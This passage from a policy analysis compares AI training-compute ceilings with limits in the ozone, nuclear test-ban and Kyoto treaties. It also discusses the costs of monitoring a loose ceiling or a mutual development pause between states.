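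The two states would then have to agree on the tests, the pass mark and who would run the tests. They would also have to decide how hard the testers should try to bring out a model's abilities, because some appear only after further training or better prompting. X would presumably resist tests of the skills its reinforcement learning was meant to improve.

The tests would also come late. X would have spent about $1.1 billion by the time its finished model failed a test, at MIRI's rough figure of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP. Testing after the initial stage would reduce that to $600 million, but the results would not show what reinforcement learning would add.

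## What limits set at or above existing plans did in other treaties

States X and Y each wanted a counting rule that restrained only the other. Governments did much the same in the mid-1980s, when two groups of countries each proposed to protect the ozone layer with a control that the group already had in place. This section describes what happened to treaty limits in that case and two others where some governments had little to give up.

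| Subject | What governments proposed | What they already did or planned | Agreed limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | A ban on most aerosol uses, or a cap on production capacity | The United States had a ban, and Europe had a cap above its output | A freeze at 1986 levels, then cuts | Repeated tightening |
| Underground nuclear tests | 50 to 600 kilotons, within the US government alone | The United States wanted some tests above 100 kilotons | 150 kilotons from 1976 | The number never changed |
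| Greenhouse gases in Russia and Ukraine | For industrial countries, 1990 levels or 15% less | Emissions far below 1990 levels | 1990 levels | Billions of tonnes of spare allowances |

### Two ozone proposals that cost their sponsors little

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, carry chlorine into the upper atmosphere, where it destroys ozone. The United States banned their non-essential use in aerosols in 1978, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* (1987). In the first international talks, the United States, Canada and several other countries, known as the Toronto Group, proposed a worldwide aerosol ban. The European Community already capped its own capacity to produce CFCs and wanted the same kind of cap worldwide.

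The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), which records a meeting held before formal talks resumed, confirms that each bloc favoured its existing policy. The American diplomat Richard Benedick, who chaired the meeting, recalled that the two blocs had in effect told each other, "I've done this to protect the ozone layer, why don't you do the same?" He warned governments against holding to positions that were "essentially painless" for them.

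The European cap required no cuts at the time, because production had not reached it. European companies exported about a third of what they produced, so a fall in exports would have left even more room under the cap. American companies had recently closed about 30% of their capacity for the two main CFCs, while European companies had closed none. A worldwide cap at existing capacity would therefore have let European companies keep their spare capacity after their American competitors had given theirs up.

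Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, presented estimates of what each proposal would achieve. If CFC production grew by 1% a year without controls, it would commit the atmosphere to about 14 parts per billion of chlorine by 2075. Bans on particular uses would lower this only to between 12 and 14, because producers could sell to other users instead. A cap at existing capacity would lower it to 11, and a cap at actual 1984 output to 7. The capacity cap would have lowered the projected chlorine level without changing anyone's current production, but by less than half as much as the output cap. Mintzer judged both blocs' proposals inadequate.

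Another paper at the meeting modelled a cap at 1.5 times 1984 output, with production growing by 3% a year. At that rate, producers would have taken about 14 years to reach the cap.

Extending the European cap to the whole world would have made it looser still. Stephen Seidel of the US Environmental Protection Agency assumed that fairness required giving every country the same allowance per person as Europe, 1.77 kilograms a year, which was far more than most countries used. He estimated that the world would then lose 7% of its ozone by 2050 and 14% by 2075.

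The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which governments signed in September 1987, went further than either proposal. It froze each country's consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then required a cut to 80% of that level from July 1993. A later step would have halved consumption by the end of the decade. Consumption had been growing, so even the freeze required governments to change course.

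Benedick's remarks suggest why countries were willing to accept a limit below their own plans. By late 1986 virtually every country at the workshop considered the risk serious enough to justify controls, and industrialists were asking governments for clearer signals about what they could sell. The danger was also shared, which in the two-state model gives both sides a reason to accept such a limit.

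Shortly before the signing, the Los Angeles Times reported, the United States proposed that the treaty take effect only after every country with at least 10% of world production had ratified it. American officials still wanted to protect their industries from competitors in countries outside the treaty, while critics feared indefinite delay. The final text instead required 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

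The parties later tightened the limits several times. In London in 1990 they agreed that industrial countries would stop producing the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the Canadian research institute IISD, attributes this to the treaty's procedure for adjusting limits as scientific evidence changes. A large enough majority can tighten the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member. If the treaty required unanimity, a single government could block the change.

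The European Community's original proposal would have allowed emissions to rise. The Council of the European Communities later approved the London amendment, in its *Council Decision of 12 December 1991*, on the grounds that current emissions were causing significant damage.

The ozone talks fit the prediction about what states ask for at first, but not the one about what they finally accept. Governments did tighten the ozone limit over time, but this gives less support for starting with a loose limit than it might seem to, because the limit they tightened already constrained them and the two painless proposals both failed.

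### Testing before the 150-kiloton limit

In March 1974, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed in principle to ban underground nuclear tests above a certain size. The Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* notes that they had not yet chosen the size. Three months later, the two countries' leaders signed a treaty with a limit of 150 kilotons, the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT.

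American officials had considered much lower and much higher limits. Ernest Graves, who worked on the negotiations, recalled a proposed limit of 50 kilotons. He asked the weapons laboratories to study it, and they concluded that it would hamper improvements to warhead designs. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) insisted that any treaty let the United States modernise its nuclear forces. It suggested limiting the seismic signal to magnitude 5.8, which corresponds to different yields in different kinds of rock.

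*On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), which draws on a Soviet participant's diary, includes William Hyland's account of the final bargaining. Hyland, Kissinger's former deputy, said the American military wanted a limit of 600 kilotons, which Kissinger thought too high. Kissinger and Gromyko settled on 200, but Kissinger then decided this was also a little high. At the Moscow summit, President Nixon proposed 150 and insisted on it, and the Soviet leaders went to another room to discuss it. The story is second-hand, and nothing in it suggests that anyone calculated 150 from a list of planned tests. Graves thought Nixon wanted a dramatic agreement to draw attention away from the Watergate scandal.

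The United States did have plans that the limit would affect. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger told officials that the threshold must be at least 100 kilotons and ordered a programme to complete all essential tests above that size by 1 January 1976. The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, so the United States could accept a limit below its largest planned tests and carry them out first.

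The US government's published list of nuclear tests includes several in Nevada between mid-1975 and March 1976 with yields above 200 kilotons. Some of these might have taken place on the same dates without a treaty. The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had often tested above 150 kilotons in the 1960s.

Soviet plans for weapons tests are less clear, but according to a 1976 White House briefing, Moscow wanted to keep the option of peaceful explosions, such as for large excavation projects, when it signed the treaty. In the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, Kissinger told colleagues that the Soviets had accepted on-site inspection of peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons, although nobody had defined inspection. A separate treaty in 1976 limited single peaceful explosions to 150 kilotons as well,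 which closed most of the gap.

The weapons limit barred both countries from testing new warheads at yields of several hundred kilotons, and The Reagan Vision credits the treaty with reducing the explosive force of new designs. According to PNND, a network of legislators who support disarmament, both governments had promised to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground weapons tests, but the treaty did not lead to a lower limit.

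Thirteen years after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the limit was still 150 kilotons and neither country had ratified the treaty. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) describes how the Soviet Union stopped testing for 18 months to show that it wanted a complete ban. The Reagan administration, backed by the military chiefs and the weapons laboratories, rejected a complete ban for the foreseeable future. It is unclear from this case whether a limit that both countries could accept had removed much of the pressure for a lower one, or whether there had never been enough pressure.

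### Spare allowances under the Kyoto Protocol

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions for the years 2008 to 2012. Before it was adopted, the European Union proposed that these countries cut emissions to 15% below 1990 levels, while the United States proposed a return to 1990 levels. Russia and Ukraine accepted limits equal to their 1990 emissions.

Russia's and Ukraine's economies had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed. By the time of the Kyoto conference, emissions had fallen by roughly a third in Russia and a half in Ukraine, so their limits were about 1.5 and 2 times what they were emitting. Even the European proposal would have set both countries' limits above their emissions at the time.

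This is far more headroom than a limit slightly above the plan would give. Both governments could argue that they needed it in case their economies recovered, which is the insurance motive that the headroom rule describes. But 1990 was also the reference year for most other countries, so the headroom may partly have been an unintended result of using that baseline.

The Kyoto Protocol let countries sell allowances they did not use, which made limits set above existing plans more damaging. Suppose that without a treaty one country would emit 70 units and another 110, and that the treaty allows them 100 and 93. If they cannot trade, the second country must cut 17 units, and together they emit 163. If they can, it buys 17 of the first country's 30 spare units and still emits 110. Both countries comply, but together they emit 180, as much as they would have without the treaty.

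By the end of 2012, Russia and Ukraine held spare allowances for several billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Many potential buyers avoided these allowances or required the seller to spend the money on environmental projects, so the surplus did less harm than it could have. Governments restricted use of the surplus when they agreed on limits for a second period, but Russia declined to join that period.

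The generous limit required nothing of Russia, but it did help to bring the country into the first period. After the United States rejected the protocol, it could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. Russia did so in 2004, presumably in part because it expected to gain from selling allowances.

Victor (2016) points out in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation* that Kyoto had a larger weakness, because most of the growth in emissions came from countries with no limits. Tighter targets for Russia and Ukraine would not have changed that.

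An AI treaty that set the same ceiling on each training run would avoid the trading problem, because a developer that trained a small model could not transfer its unused FLOP to a rival. The problem could return if a treaty divided a world total of computation into tradable shares.

### What compliance does and does not prove

Russia and Ukraine met their limits easily, but that is weak evidence that they would have met stricter ones. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in general in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that governments usually keep their treaty commitments even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs and his colleagues replied that governments may comply because they choose treaties that require little of them.

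A treaty's depth is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually gives each state more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so it needs stronger punishment. States' compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that a deep one would survive without enforcement.

Suppose four states plan training runs of 10^25, 10^26, 10^26.5 and 10^27 FLOP. Under a ceiling of 10^27, all four comply and none trains less than it planned. Under a ceiling of 10^26, two states have to cut back. If one of them cheats, compliance falls to 75%, but the treaty still restrains one state, while the looser treaty restrains none.

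Downs and his colleagues wrote in 1996 that a plan to protect the Mediterranean "achieved consensus by eliminating any meaningful restrictions on dumping", and that pollution then increased. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues quote their article in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*

Bernauer and colleagues doubt that governments have to weaken a treaty to get others to join. In data on more than 200 global environmental treaties, they found that specific obligations reduced the number of countries that ratified, while monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Dispute settlement procedures and offers of financial or technical help increased ratification.

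These results cover only treaties that governments managed to negotiate. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never get that far. They also cite a model by Gilligan (2004) in which adding members makes an agreement shallower only if all members must adopt the same policy. An AI ceiling would be that kind of policy, so their optimism may apply less to it than to treaties that give each country its own target.

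Governments largely carried out the deep cuts in the ozone treaty, which counts against the view that only shallow agreements get high compliance. Substitutes that turned out to be affordable helped them, as did restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. Developers of the largest AI models have no obvious substitute for computation except better algorithms, which would undermine the limit.

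### What a loose ceiling can still achieve

A cap that requires no immediate changes may still become restrictive. The CFC cap was 1.5 times producers' output, a level they would have taken 14 years to reach. At fivefold growth a year, AI developers would reach an equivalent cap in three months. A government that agreed to such a cap because it didn't affect current plans would soon have to comply with it, break it or ask for a higher one.

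A limit set above existing plans can also rule out a sudden, unplanned expansion. In Mintzer's estimates, ruling out such an expansion accounted for the whole benefit of the European capacity cap. The AI equivalent would be a government unexpectedly pooling its companies' chips for one enormous training run. This protection matters most to a state that fears such a surprise, and it depends on detecting the run in time.

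Negotiators might value the procedures that come with a limit more than the limit itself. The 1974 test ban confined weapons tests to named sites and required the two governments to exchange geological data, which helped each estimate the size of the other's explosions. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko argued that both sides could do as they liked below the threshold. Kissinger objected that they still had to specify where they would test. A limit that left most tests alone could therefore still make them somewhat more open.

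The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reports that the US and Soviet governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit while the treaty awaited ratification. The US Senate approved the treaty only in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed, by 98 votes to 0. By then negotiators had added seismic monitoring and on-site inspection. A treaty on AI training could not wait that long for inspections.

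Victor gives trade as a more encouraging example. Negotiators began in the 1940s with simple agreements that suited each country's interests, so countries had little reason to break them. Over later rounds, negotiators moved on to harder problems. Victor thinks the 2015 Paris climate agreement could develop the same way, because countries choose their own pledges and make new ones every five years. He also cites research on pollution in the North Sea, where regular high-level conferences and progress reviews helped turn ambitious goals into practical plans.

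Tariffs are easier to lower step by step than AI ceilings, because each government lowers its tariffs in return for concessions on other products. A leading AI state would have to give up its largest training runs every time the parties lowered a common ceiling.

The ozone and test-ban treaties both provided for further steps, but only the ozone parties took them. They had mounting evidence of harm and a voting procedure that could bind a reluctant member. The test-ban parties had promised only to keep negotiating. An AI treaty that starts with a loose limit would therefore need more than a review clause if its parties expected to tighten the limit.

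### When a limit becomes a target

A limit can also encourage the activity it covers. At the 1986 ozone workshop, some experts pointed out that talk of freezing production capacity gave countries a reason to build plants at once, in case they could not build them later. An AI ceiling based on past training would likewise give states a reason to train more before the ceiling was set.

Once an AI treaty takes effect, its limit may come to look like the normal size for an advanced model. The Washington naval treaty's limit of 10,000 tons for cruisers became the standard that the major navies built to, because a navy with smaller cruisers risked losing to one that built up to the limit. States that see AI as a military race would have a similar reason to train up to the limit, and a developer might find it easier to raise money for a run that governments had declared acceptable.

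States and companies do not always go up to a limit. European CFC producers stayed below their capacity cap, and most governments charge tariffs below their agreed maximums. In both cases, going up to the limit would have brought costs and no advantage over a rival. Large training runs are expensive too, so few developers would probably train up to a ceiling far above anyone's budget. A trailing state seems more likely to aim for a ceiling it could reach with some effort.

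### Who would pay to monitor a loose ceiling

Even a loose limit needs monitoring to prevent surprises. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by Gan, shows how the benefit of an agreement limits what governments will give up for it. In its example, two countries consider pausing AI development. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other does not respond in time, the country that advanced gets 3.2.

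Each country therefore gains 1.5 from a mutual pause. Of this, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saving the cost of development. Neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, since at a higher price it would do better to race.

A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the race, with a payoff of 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as for complying. Inspectors do not have to be certain of catching every violation, but they have to find violations while the other country can still respond.

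Chips accumulate as the pause goes on, which leaves less time to respond, so each country must pay for more intensive monitoring to keep the chance at 32%.

| Months into the pause | Months left to respond to cheating | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the pause | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
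| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The monitoring cost overtakes the gain after 18.9 months. If that cost were halved, the pause could last until month 31.8, and if it were doubled, the pause could not begin. At the original cost, two countries with equal computing power could not sustain a pause if one were six months behind in capability, because the follower would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Even when the gain exceeds the monitoring cost, both countries might race because each expects the other to.

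Gan does not analyse a ceiling on training runs, but we can infer from the model that a ceiling that changes nobody's plans would neither reduce the risk of catastrophe nor save development costs. Both parts of the 1.5 gain would disappear, leaving the countries with nothing to offset the cost of monitoring.

A loose ceiling might still be useful as insurance. Suppose it matters only if the two countries would otherwise race past it, and that preventing such a race is worth the same 1.5. The countries must pay the inspectors whether or not the danger arises. With 12 months to respond, monitoring costs 0.86, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a race is at least 57%. If the chance is 20%, the expected gain is 0.3, about a third of the cost.

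Monitoring a high ceiling could cost less than monitoring a pause, because the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. Governments might also want the inspections for other reasons, such as checking how developers secure their models. Gan finds that if both countries commit to the same safety research, the gain from a pause rises from 1.5 to 1.6 and the pause can last until month 25.5. A similar commitment could give governments a reason to pay for inspections while the ceiling was still too high to constrain training.

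States could also postpone inspections until one state's plans approached the ceiling. No state would have a reason to cheat before then, so the treaty would impose almost no burden. But inspectors need time to gain access and install equipment, and a rival about to exceed the ceiling would have the most reason to delay them.
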